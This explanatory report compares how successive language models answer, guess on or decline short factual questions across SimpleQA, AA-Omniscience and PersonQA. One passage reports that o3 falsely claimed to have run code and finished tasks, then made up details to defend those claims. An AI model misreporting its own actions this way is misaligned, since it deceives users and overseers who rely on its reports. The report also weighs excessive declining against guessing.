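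Stated confidence tracks accuracy more clearly on SimpleQA than in o3's results, perhaps partly because the questions differ. SimpleQA mixes facts that a model recalls reliably with others that rarely appeared in its training data, whereas Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that leading models had already answered incorrectly. A relationship between confidence and accuracy is easier to show when accuracy varies a lot from question to question. Trainers also chose the SimpleQA questions partly for difficulty, keeping one only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. This filter makes overconfidence look somewhat worse than it would on ordinary questions, though it is much weaker than one that requires several models to fail.

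In the second experiment, the researchers measured confidence by how often each model gave its most common answer in 100 attempts. Again, accuracy rose with this frequency in all four models, and the larger model in each pair was better calibrated. For o1-preview, this frequency roughly equaled accuracy.

Part of that close match may come from the grading, which compared replies as text. "Sugeno" and "Michio Sugeno" could count as different answers, which would lower the measured frequency and hide some overconfidence. Even so, o1-preview's answers varied from one attempt to the next about as much as its accuracy warranted, while the percentages it wrote were too high. The variation therefore contained usable information about the model's uncertainty that a single request for a number did not bring out. Repeated sampling can recover that information from a closed model, but it takes 100 times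 as much computation, which Han and colleagues considered prohibitive for hard reasoning problems.

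## Short factual questions put to successive models

A simpler way to compare generations is to ignore confidence, ask each new model the same short questions without search, and count how many it gets right, gets wrong and declines. Between 2024 and late 2025, the leading models' wrong answers fell, mostly because they got more questions right. Wrong answers fell even more for OpenAI's small models, but this was because they declined more questions.

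### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a superstition or false belief. One asks whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 answered that it can help. Lin and colleagues tested many of their draft questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model.

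The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers 58% of the time, while a person with internet access was truthful 94% of the time. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, and the largest in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

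As the mirror example also shows, an answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could score 100% by writing "No comment" every time. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Evasive answers don't explain the whole trend, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the true and false answers. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. The most likely explanation is that the larger models had learned the misconceptions along with the facts.

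Lin and colleagues correctly expected fine-tuning to help more than increasing model size alone. InstructGPT and other models with new training methods scored higher, and OpenAI's post-training later raised GPT-4's score far above its base version's.

The test is now a poor guide to new models. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the tests that modern models have saturated, which means their scores are too close to the top to tell them apart. Two outside checkers also disagreed with 6–7% of the reference answers, although some of those disagreements were probably the checkers' mistakes. A model can also learn to reject common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and still invent facts such as a stranger's birthday.

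### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

SimpleQA, released in 2024, instead tests knowledge of obscure facts, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). Each question needed a single, unchanging answer that was available by the end of 2023. The trainer writing a question could ask which city Barack and Michelle Obama met in, but not where they met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. A second trainer answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched.

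The trainers kept a question only if at least one of four model answers was wrong. For most of the project, those answers came from GPT-4 models of different dates. Near the end, the team replaced one of these models with GPT-3.5 to let in some easier questions. The filter may slightly lower the score of GPT-4o, which is closely related to the GPT-4 models. But the Claude models of the time, which were not used in the filter, also answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly, so the set is hard for models in general.

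A ChatGPT model grades each reply as right, wrong or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 of its grades and disagreed with two. They also had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions. After setting aside the trainer's and the grader's mistakes, they found that 2.8% of the questions were faulty. One, for example, had two correct answers because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in two different years.

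### Right, wrong and declined

The figures below are for SimpleQA's original 4,326 questions. The o3 and GPT-5 figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro figures come from the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, from runs without the safeguard they added. The rest are from Wei and colleagues.

| Developer | Model | Year | Right | Wrong | Declined |
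|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2024 | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| | o1-preview | 2024 | 43% | 48% | 9% |
| | o3 | 2025 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| | GPT-5 (reasoning) | 2025 | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 24% | 37% | 40% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 29% | 36% | 35% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 71% | 28% | 1% |

(Rounding makes one row add up to 101%.)

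Since the three shares add up to 100%, any fall in wrong answers must equal the rise in right answers plus the rise in declined ones:

$$\text{fall in wrong} = \text{rise in right} + \text{rise in declined}.$$

Wrong answers fell by 21 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, with 17 points coming from more right answers and 4 from declining to answer more often. About two thirds of the initial drop, from GPT-4o to o1-preview, came from declining more often. o3 almost never declined, so it got 11 points more right than o1-preview but only 2 points fewer wrong. GPT-5 got 6 points fewer wrong than o3, nearly all because it declined more often.

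Claude 3 Opus declined to answer far more often than GPT-4o, so it gave many fewer wrong answers, even though it also gave fewer correct ones. Claude Opus 4.5's share of correct answers was about 13 percentage points higher than Claude 3 Opus's, and its share of wrong answers was 7 points lower. Wrong answers would have fallen further if Claude Opus 4.5 had declined as often as Claude 3 Opus.

These splits are approximate because the same model can score differently from one test to another. OpenAI reported 44% right for a later version of GPT-4o, six points above the 2024 figure. Compared with that version, wrong answers fell by only 12 points, almost entirely because more answers were right. Kalai and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 49% right, not 55%. A gap of five or six points between separate tests may therefore reflect the prompt, the settings or the model version.

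The formula also treats right answers as knowledge, which is only roughly correct. A model that declines whenever it is unsure gives up some answers it would have guessed correctly, so it may know more than its score suggests. A score can also overstate what a model knows, because some right answers are lucky guesses.

### What Google corrected

Haas and colleagues at Google reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They first removed questions that shared a source page or were nearly the same as others. The original set had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They then removed questions whose source sites restrict how AI developers use their pages, and balanced the topics and answer types. Dates and people's names had made up more than half of the original answers.

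That left 1,218 questions, which Haas and colleagues checked against several sources. They removed 145 of them, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted, and corrected some of the others. This is about four times the share of faulty questions that Wei and colleagues had estimated. Much of the difference may arise because Haas and colleagues had already repeatedly favored questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong, and all three are likely to be marked wrong on a question whose answer key is wrong.

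The grading also changed. The answer key now gives a range for many numbers, so an answer of 8,333 for the number of UN volunteers in 2019 counts as right, although the exact figure is 8,282. A reply that lists several candidates without choosing one now counts as declined, whereas under the original rules it could count as wrong.

The repairs raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4, so faults in the test accounted for roughly four points of its apparent failures. The score is an F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones, and is close to plain accuracy for a model that rarely declines to answer. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 of the easier questions to keep the test difficult, which lowered the score to 55.6, almost the same as on the original SimpleQA.

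Their results for three families are below. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published figures.

| Developer | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Errors per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 65% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 59.5% | 0.7% | 60% |
| | o3 | 51.6% | 47.7% | 0.7% | 48% |
| | GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 46% |
| | o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 76% |
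| | GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 57% |
| | GPT-5 Nano | 10.2% | 32.0% | 57.8% | 76% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 46% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 21.4% | 66.1% | 63% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 44% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 71% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2% | 73.8% | 16.0% | 88% |

The pattern among OpenAI's large models is the same as on the original questions, but the selection of questions exaggerates the progress. GPT-5's F-score is 17 points higher than GPT-4o's on the new set but only 12 points higher on SimpleQA, with the same grader. GPT-4o was one of the three models used to pick out hard questions, which probably explains most of the difference between the two sets. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also scored about four points lower on the new set than on SimpleQA, perhaps because they share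 mistakes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The improvement among Google's models comes from greater knowledge rather than from declining more questions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The company didn't publish the split between wrong and declined answers, but both models declined only about 1% of questions in the tests above. Gemini 3 Pro therefore probably answered about 27% of the questions wrong, compared with about 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

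Claude Opus 4 has the lowest error rate in the table. Compared with Claude 3 Opus on the original set, it got slightly fewer questions right and less than half as many wrong, so the whole drop in errors came from declining more often. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about half as often as Opus 4, and its error rate was almost twice as high. These comparisons are rough because the prompts and question sets differ, but they suggest that the error rates of Anthropic's models have depended as much on how readily each model declines as on its knowledge.

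### Small and large models of the same generation

In every family, the larger model gets more questions right and makes fewer errors per attempt, but it can still give more wrong answers overall when the smaller model declines more often. GPT-5 answers 44% of questions wrong and GPT-5 Mini only 23%, because Mini declines most questions. Similarly, on the original SimpleQA, Claude 3 Opus answered 37% of questions wrong and declined 40%, while the smaller Haiku answered 20% wrong and declined 75%. Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Flash Lite declines often, so Pro's higher accuracy means it gives far fewer wrong answers.

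OpenAI suggests that a small model sometimes recognizes its limits more easily. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough. That may be part of the explanation, but small size alone doesn't make a model cautious. GPT-4o mini declined fewer than 1% of SimpleQA questions and got 90% of them wrong. o4-mini also rarely declined, but its successor declined more than half the questions. A change that large between two small models must come mainly from training.

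### Limits of the series

Models may be getting more answers right partly because they have seen the questions in training. The questions are public, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on them. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the original 4,326 questions, so a model could improve a lot by memorizing Wikipedia more thoroughly and remain just as unreliable about facts that appear only elsewhere. The scores are also a poor measure of assistants that can search the web. The models that Haas and colleagues tested got almost everything right when they could search.

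In August 2026, Epoch AI changed its prompt to discourage models from declining to answer. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% when the prompt contained only the question. The new prompt describes the task as "a guessing game, not a test" and states that wrong answers carry no penalty. Among the models Epoch AI retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

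This makes the comparison of knowledge fairer, because cautious models no longer lose credit for declining questions they might have answered correctly. It also removes most of the information about hallucination. When a model declines almost nothing, its error rate is about 100% minus its accuracy, and neither figure shows how it would behave if a user asked the question normally. Epoch AI has retired its older scores, so its current figures can't show whether newer models have become more or less willing to decline.

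The figures above stop at GPT-5 for OpenAI and Gemini 3 Pro for Google, both of which now have successors. Anthropic has published results for later models, but in less detail. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had the highest net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of its models on SimpleQA Verified. Anthropic took this as a sign of "better calibration than previous models", but the net score can rise without better calibration. Suppose one model gets 40 questions right, 40 wrong and declines 20, and its successor gets 60 right, 30 wrong and declines 10. The net score rises from 0 to 30, but the share of questions the model can't answer and guesses on anyway also rises, from 67% to 75%.

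By September 2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting SimpleQA Verified results for new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses only AA-Omniscience to test closed-book factual knowledge. On that test, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

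## Whether stronger models decline questions they cannot answer

According to a 2024 study in *Nature*, larger and better-trained models usually give plausible wrong answers where earlier models avoided answering. The change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 fits this pattern. Newer tests partly support the finding. The largest model in a generation usually guesses the most, but the guessing rate has both risen and fallen between versions, once changing by 41 points with almost no change in accuracy.

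### Fewer evasions, more wrong answers

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which a group of scientists developed openly. "Instructable" refers to post-training, so the comparison covers both larger models and more heavily tuned ones. The models added numbers, unscrambled anagrams, named places, answered science questions and rearranged information, for example by rewriting a date in another format.

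The researchers rated the questions in each kind of task by how hard people would expect them to be, so a 19-letter anagram counts as harder than a five-letter one. They then sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

The models made more mistakes on harder tasks, as people would expect, but they also made some on the easiest. Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* describes this as the absence of a "safe zone" in which users can trust a model completely. Newer models improved mainly on hard tasks and very little on easy ones. The mismatch between what people find hard and where models fail grew in these families, although Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested in 2022 that it might diminish over time.

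The newer models were much more likely to give a wrong answer than to avoid the question. They avoided hard questions no more often than easy ones, whereas people tend to hold back more as problems get harder.

Wrong answers would matter less if users caught them, so the researchers asked people to check models' answers. The participants could tell which tasks were hard, but they still often accepted wrong answers to those tasks as correct, even though they could reply "I'm not sure".

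A model can become "less reliable" in this sense while becoming more accurate. For example, a hypothetical older model might get 20 of 100 questions right, avoid 50 and get 30 wrong, while a newer one gets 50 right, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong. The newer model gives 50% more wrong answers, and the guessing rate rises from 38% to 90%. But it also gives more than twice as many right answers, and errors per attempt fall from 60% to 47%. Whether it is less reliable depends on whether the user can spot the 45 errors, so the argument depends heavily on the test with human checkers.

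### Objections to the study

The study by Zhou and colleagues did not cover Claude, Gemini or any reasoning model, but their supplementary document gives examples from o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In one, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On tasks from the hardest 1%, the two o1 models often spent 50 to 140 seconds thinking and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

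Zhou and colleagues call these examples anecdotal. They show that the behavior occurs in newer models, but not how often. On SimpleQA, the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% of questions. The tasks may explain some of the difference. Perhaps a model can detect that it has never seen a fact, but is less able to detect that it is about to make an error in a long addition.

Another objection is that the prompts did not invite the models to decline. Someone who asks for the answer to a sum presumably wants an attempt, and a model that makes one has arguably done as asked. Epoch AI nearly eliminated declined answers on SimpleQA Verified by changing the prompt, which shows how strongly wording can affect abstention.

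The meaning of "avoidant" is also a problem. A pretrained model that responds to a question with unrelated text hasn't asserted a wrong answer, but it hasn't recognized the limits of its knowledge either. If such replies count as avoidance, tuned models appear less cautious partly because they have been taught to answer questions. The study also found that avoidance doesn't rise with difficulty. That makes it a poor signal of what a model knows, so losing it harms users less than one might conclude from the raw numbers.

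### A test that invites models to decline

AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, avoids the objection about prompts. Models are told to make it clear if they don't know the answer or need more context or tools, and are told that this is better than answering wrongly. They can't search.

The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case from 2020. It also tested the questions on models from several companies to make sure they were hard enough.

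A second model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The rules are more lenient towards hedged guesses than SimpleQA's. If a model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the answer counts as not attempted. But the rules are strict about precision, and giving a software version as "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" counts as incorrect. The guessing rate therefore includes some errors that few people would call hallucinations.

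The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The guessing rate follows from the index and the accuracy:

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{index}/100}{1 - \text{accuracy}}.$$

In April 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20 for GPT-5.5. The model therefore answered 37% of all questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 43% it did not answer correctly gives a guessing rate of about 86%.

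Many models decline when the prompt invites them to. GPT-4o declined only about 1% of SimpleQA questions. On AA-Omniscience, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o declined or only partly answered 31% of questions, and the November version 50%. The two benchmarks use different questions, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference, but the result supports the objection to the *Nature* study.

### Larger and smaller models

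The invitation doesn't remove the effect of size. Jackson and colleagues published these guessing rates in March 2026, with reasoning switched on for the models that had it. The rate for the largest Llama comes from their launch article.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku: 26% | Sonnet: 47% | Opus: 60% |
| GPT-5 | nano: 56% | mini: 54% | GPT-5: 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite: 75% | Flash: 71% | Pro: 87% |
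| Qwen3.5 | 4B: 80% | 27B: 80% | 397B: 89% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 42% | 70B: 75% | 405B: 51% |

In four of the five families, the largest model guesses the most. Those four families also become more accurate at every step up in size, so the most accurate model in each is the least likely to decline questions it can't answer. This result is close to what Zhou and colleagues found, but it comes from newer models and a prompt that asks for caution.

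A larger model can decline a smaller share of the questions it cannot answer and still give fewer wrong answers in total, because it answers more questions correctly. From the smallest model to the largest, wrong answers rose from 22% to 32% of all questions in the Claude family and from 46% to 49% in GPT-5, but fell from 62% to 53% in Gemini 2.5 and from 70% to 61% in Qwen3.5.

Partial knowledge is one likely reason for the pattern, as in OpenAI's example of the model that knows a little Māori. Another is that the questions a strong model misses are disproportionately those where it has learned something false or confused two similar facts. Nobody has tested these explanations on AA-Omniscience.

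Across families, a model's size is a poor predictor of how often it guesses. Gemma 3 4B guessed on 99% of the questions it did not get right, while in September 2026 the smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of any model, 1%. A model with about a billion parameters can answer few of these questions correctly, so MiniCPM5-1B must decline or only partly answer nearly all of them. General ability is also a poor predictor. Jackson and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis' broad index of ability but guessed often, whereas the older Llama 3.1 405B did better on AA-Omniscience than many models that were more capable overall.

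### Successive versions

The table below follows three companies' leading models on the original questions. The shares of wrong and unanswered questions are calculated from the published accuracies, guessing rates and index scores. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, the guessing rate could be off by about four points because the published inputs are rounded.

| Developer | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guessing rate |
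|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 8% | 87% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 41% | 49% | 11% | 82% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 38% | 32% | 30% | 51% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 80% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 32% | 22% | 60% |
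| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 33% | 21% | 61% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

Google's models are the clearest example of knowledge and guessing changing separately. Gemini 3 Pro took first place soon after the test's launch, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed its lead mainly to accuracy. It answered far more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but guessed slightly more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered almost the same share of questions correctly and nearly halved the number of wrong answers. This improvement almost certainly came from post-training, because the model's knowledge had not noticeably increased.

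OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also guessed much less than GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 returned to about the old rate, and GPT-5.5 guessed more than any of them. The next generation looks more cautious. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported an index of 44 for GPT-6 Astra. Its accuracy was at most 65%, because it was not among the three most accurate models on the leaderboard and the third scored 65%. By the formula above, its guessing rate was at most about 64%, even allowing for rounding.

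Anthropic's series moved the other way, toward more guessing. At launch, Claude models had the three lowest guessing rates, and Jackson and colleagues attributed Claude Opus 4.1's first place to its low rate. By Claude Fable 5.1, the rate had risen to roughly 73%. Over the same period, wrong answers fell from 31% to 24% of all questions because the newer model knew much more. Someone asking these questions would get fewer wrong answers from Fable 5.1 than from Opus 4.1, but would less often get a warning when the model didn't know.

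How much a model guesses depends more on how a company trained that particular version than on which company it was. The developer looked like a good predictor of guessing in November 2025, but it no longer is. xAI's Grok 4 had a rate of 64%, and by April 2026 a version of its successor, Grok 4.20, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard at 17%.

The comparisons have some weaknesses. Artificial Analysis seems to have changed the test or the models' settings between updates, since GPT-5's accuracy was 39% at launch and 41% in March. Settings also affect how often a model guesses. Claude Opus 4.6's guess rate was 76% without reasoning and 61% with it. The test's makers chose questions that leading models found difficult, so the rates are probably higher than they would be on everyday questions.

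### The revised test

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in December 2026, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score (the new name for the index) of 67. It therefore answers about 12% of questions wrongly and has a guessing rate of about 57%, give or take six points. Fable 5.1's index was 43 on the old questions. Most models score lower on the new set, so the improvement is probably real, and it includes fewer guesses as well as more knowledge.

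Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest guessing rates, each guessing on 4% of the questions it didn't get right. Small models often had the lowest rates before, which they could achieve with little knowledge by declining many questions. That is unlikely to explain the Google models' low rates. Two versions earlier in the Pro line, a leading Google model had a guessing rate of 91%, so a capable model's rate can fall sharply within about a year.

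Despite this low rate, Argon does not lead overall. No Gemini model has one of the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Because Argon guesses on only 4% of the questions it misses, its net score is just below its accuracy. It therefore answers at most about 66% of the questions correctly and must leave at least about a third without a full answer.

### Why a knowledgeable model can still guess

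The guessing rate excludes questions a model answers correctly, so a model can have the highest accuracy and still have a high guessing rate, as GPT-5.5 did in April 2026.

Guessing also raises accuracy. Suppose an invented model faces 100 questions. It has a 98% chance of being right on 50 of them, 75% on another 20 and 20% on the last 30. Its knowledge is fixed, but its scores depend on when it chooses to answer:

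| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 40 |
| Answer if at least 75% sure | 64 | 6 | 30 | 17% | 58 |
| Answer only if 98% sure | 49 | 1 | 50 | 2% | 48 |

A policy of answering every question gives the highest accuracy and the worst guessing rate. A company that cares most about accuracy, as the incentive account of hallucination says companies do, would choose this policy. Its model would then look both the most knowledgeable and the least aware of its limits, even though it can distinguish its doubtful answers from its reliable ones.

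### What too much caution costs

The policy in the last row of the same table has the lowest guessing rate but not the best net score. It gives 5 fewer wrong answers than the middle policy, but also 15 fewer right ones. That makes it worse for someone asking about the history of a building. The two policies are equally good if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good. If the harm is greater than that, the more cautious policy is better, and a pharmacist checking a dose might reasonably prefer it.

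In practice, models have so far become more cautious while losing few right answers. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, right answers fell by 3 points and wrong answers by 17. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, right answers fell by less than a point and wrong answers by 18. The models' knowledge may also have changed between versions, which would hide some of the right answers lost to caution. But on these figures, most of the answers that the newer models withheld would have been wrong. A user would prefer GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 only if they valued a right answer at more than five times the harm of a wrong one.

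Once a model has stopped making its wildest guesses, it can only become more cautious by withholding answers that are often right. Claude Fable 5.2 gives at least 13 more right answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Argon, but also roughly ten more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on whether the user can check the answers.

The effect of declining also depends on what happens next. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which has relatively little factual knowledge but seldom guesses, may suit systems that can look things up. In those systems, an unnecessary "I don't know" leads to a search and a short delay, whereas without search the user loses an answer the model could have given.

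Measures that reward caution can reward it too much. Artificial Analysis now gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in its overall Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low guessing rate. A model that declined every question would still get a third of the AA-Omniscience credit.

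## Higher hallucination rates in some reasoning models

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its newest reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, hallucinated far more often than the older o1 on questions about people. The evidence suggests that the difference comes from how developers train each model, and especially from whether the trained model still declines to answer some questions. Reasoning can raise or lower the error rate, although press reports took OpenAI's results to mean that it makes models less truthful.

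### The PersonQA results

PersonQA is OpenAI's set of closed-book questions about people, based on publicly available facts. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test, so outsiders can't inspect the questions. He also doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

The figures below come from the system cards, or safety reports, that OpenAI published for o1 (2024), o3-mini (2025), GPT-4.5 (2025), and o3 and o4-mini (2025). The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures.

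| Model | Reasoning model? | Right | Wrong | Neither | Errors per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 28% | 52% | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 78% | 19% | 3% | 20% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 20% | 27% | 53% | 58% |
| o1, December 2024 | Yes | 55% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 22% | 15% | 64% | 41% |
| o1, April 2025 | Yes | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
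| o3 | Yes | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

(The GPT-4.5 card lists GPT-4o at 28% right and 52% wrong. Two other cards give those figures for GPT-4o mini, so the table uses the o1 card for both.)

OpenAI doesn't state whether "accuracy" and "hallucination rate" are shares of all questions or only of attempted answers. They are almost certainly shares of all questions, because their sums range from 37% to 97%, whereas shares of attempted answers would add up to about 100% for every model.

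o3's error rate was twice o1's and o4-mini's was three times as high. But o1 is also a reasoning model, so this comparison can't show what reasoning does. Against models that answer straight away, the newer pair look ordinary. o3 gave slightly more wrong answers than GPT-4o and considerably more right ones, and o4-mini beat GPT-4o mini on both counts. On SimpleQA, the April card gives o3 an error rate of 51% and o4-mini 79%, compared with 61% for GPT-4o and 90% for GPT-4o mini in the o1 card. The unusual model was o1, which was both fairly knowledgeable and fairly cautious.

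GPT-4.5 doesn't reason before answering, yet it answered by far the most PersonQA questions correctly. It also beat o1 on SimpleQA, where OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that it got 62.5% of questions right and 37.1% wrong. OpenAI described it as its largest and most knowledgeable model at the time, and a model with enough knowledge can have a low error rate while declining almost no questions.

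### Whether o3 simply answered more

OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes both more accurate and more inaccurate ones. The results support this as a partial explanation. From the April version of o1 to o3, the share of questions attempted rose from 63% to 92%, with correct answers up 12 percentage points and wrong answers up 17.

The increase in attempts explains only part of the rise. If o3 had been wrong on 25% of the questions it attempted, as o1 was, it would have answered about 23% of all questions wrongly. It actually answered 33% wrongly, so around 10 of the 17 extra percentage points come from a higher error rate per attempt. o1 may have declined mainly hard questions that o3 then tried, or o3 may have missed some questions that o1 had answered correctly. We can't tell which, because OpenAI has not published results for individual questions.

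The explanation looks weaker when o3 is compared with the December version of o1. On PersonQA, attempts rose by 17 percentage points but correct answers rose by only 4. On SimpleQA, attempts rose by 9 points and correct answers by 2. In each case, answering more questions also produced more wrong answers. On the April PersonQA figures, o3 is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 times the benefit of a right one.

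The explanation fails for o4-mini, whose share of right answers was 11 percentage points lower than o1's and whose share of wrong answers was 32 points higher. OpenAI attributes this to o4-mini's size, saying that smaller models have less knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. Smaller models clearly do have less knowledge, but o3-mini, released less than three months earlier, gave even fewer right answers on this test and less than a third as many wrong ones, because it left most questions unanswered. Lack of knowledge limits how many questions a model can get right, but the model can still leave the rest unanswered.

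### Invented actions and wider claims

o3 made false claims about its own actions as well as about people. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version in April 2025 and found that it often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so. When a user questioned such a claim, the model often made up more details to defend it. Transluce suggested one cause specific to reasoning models: they lose their earlier chains of thought as a conversation goes on. A model that no longer has access to the reasoning behind a number may make up a plausible account when asked how it got there. OpenAI later acknowledged that o3 sometimes misreported its actions or claimed to have finished tasks that it hadn't.

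A New York Times article, republished by The Star as *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), reported more broadly that reasoning systems from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek were producing more errors, with rates as high as 79% on one test. Tangermann discussed the same theme in *The AI Industry Has a Huge Problem*. The 79% is o4-mini's error rate on SimpleQA, which was 11 points lower than GPT-4o mini's. The Times also cited document summary tests on which reasoning models did worse, but those measure a different skill. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that hallucinations "are not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models".

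### Rewards for the final answer

The best-tested explanation is that the reward encourages guessing, just as right-or-wrong benchmarks do. When developers train a model on automatically checked answers, they usually give no reward for either a refusal or a mistake.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters in this way on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They then gave the models problems with no determinable answer. In one, somebody writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the integers start at 1, so the erased number is 7. Without that detail, it could also be 21, 37 or 40. A model with the standard training assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

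Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Even so, after training the models refused at most 9% of the unanswerable questions in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and 16% in the other. Refusal rates had fallen in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%.

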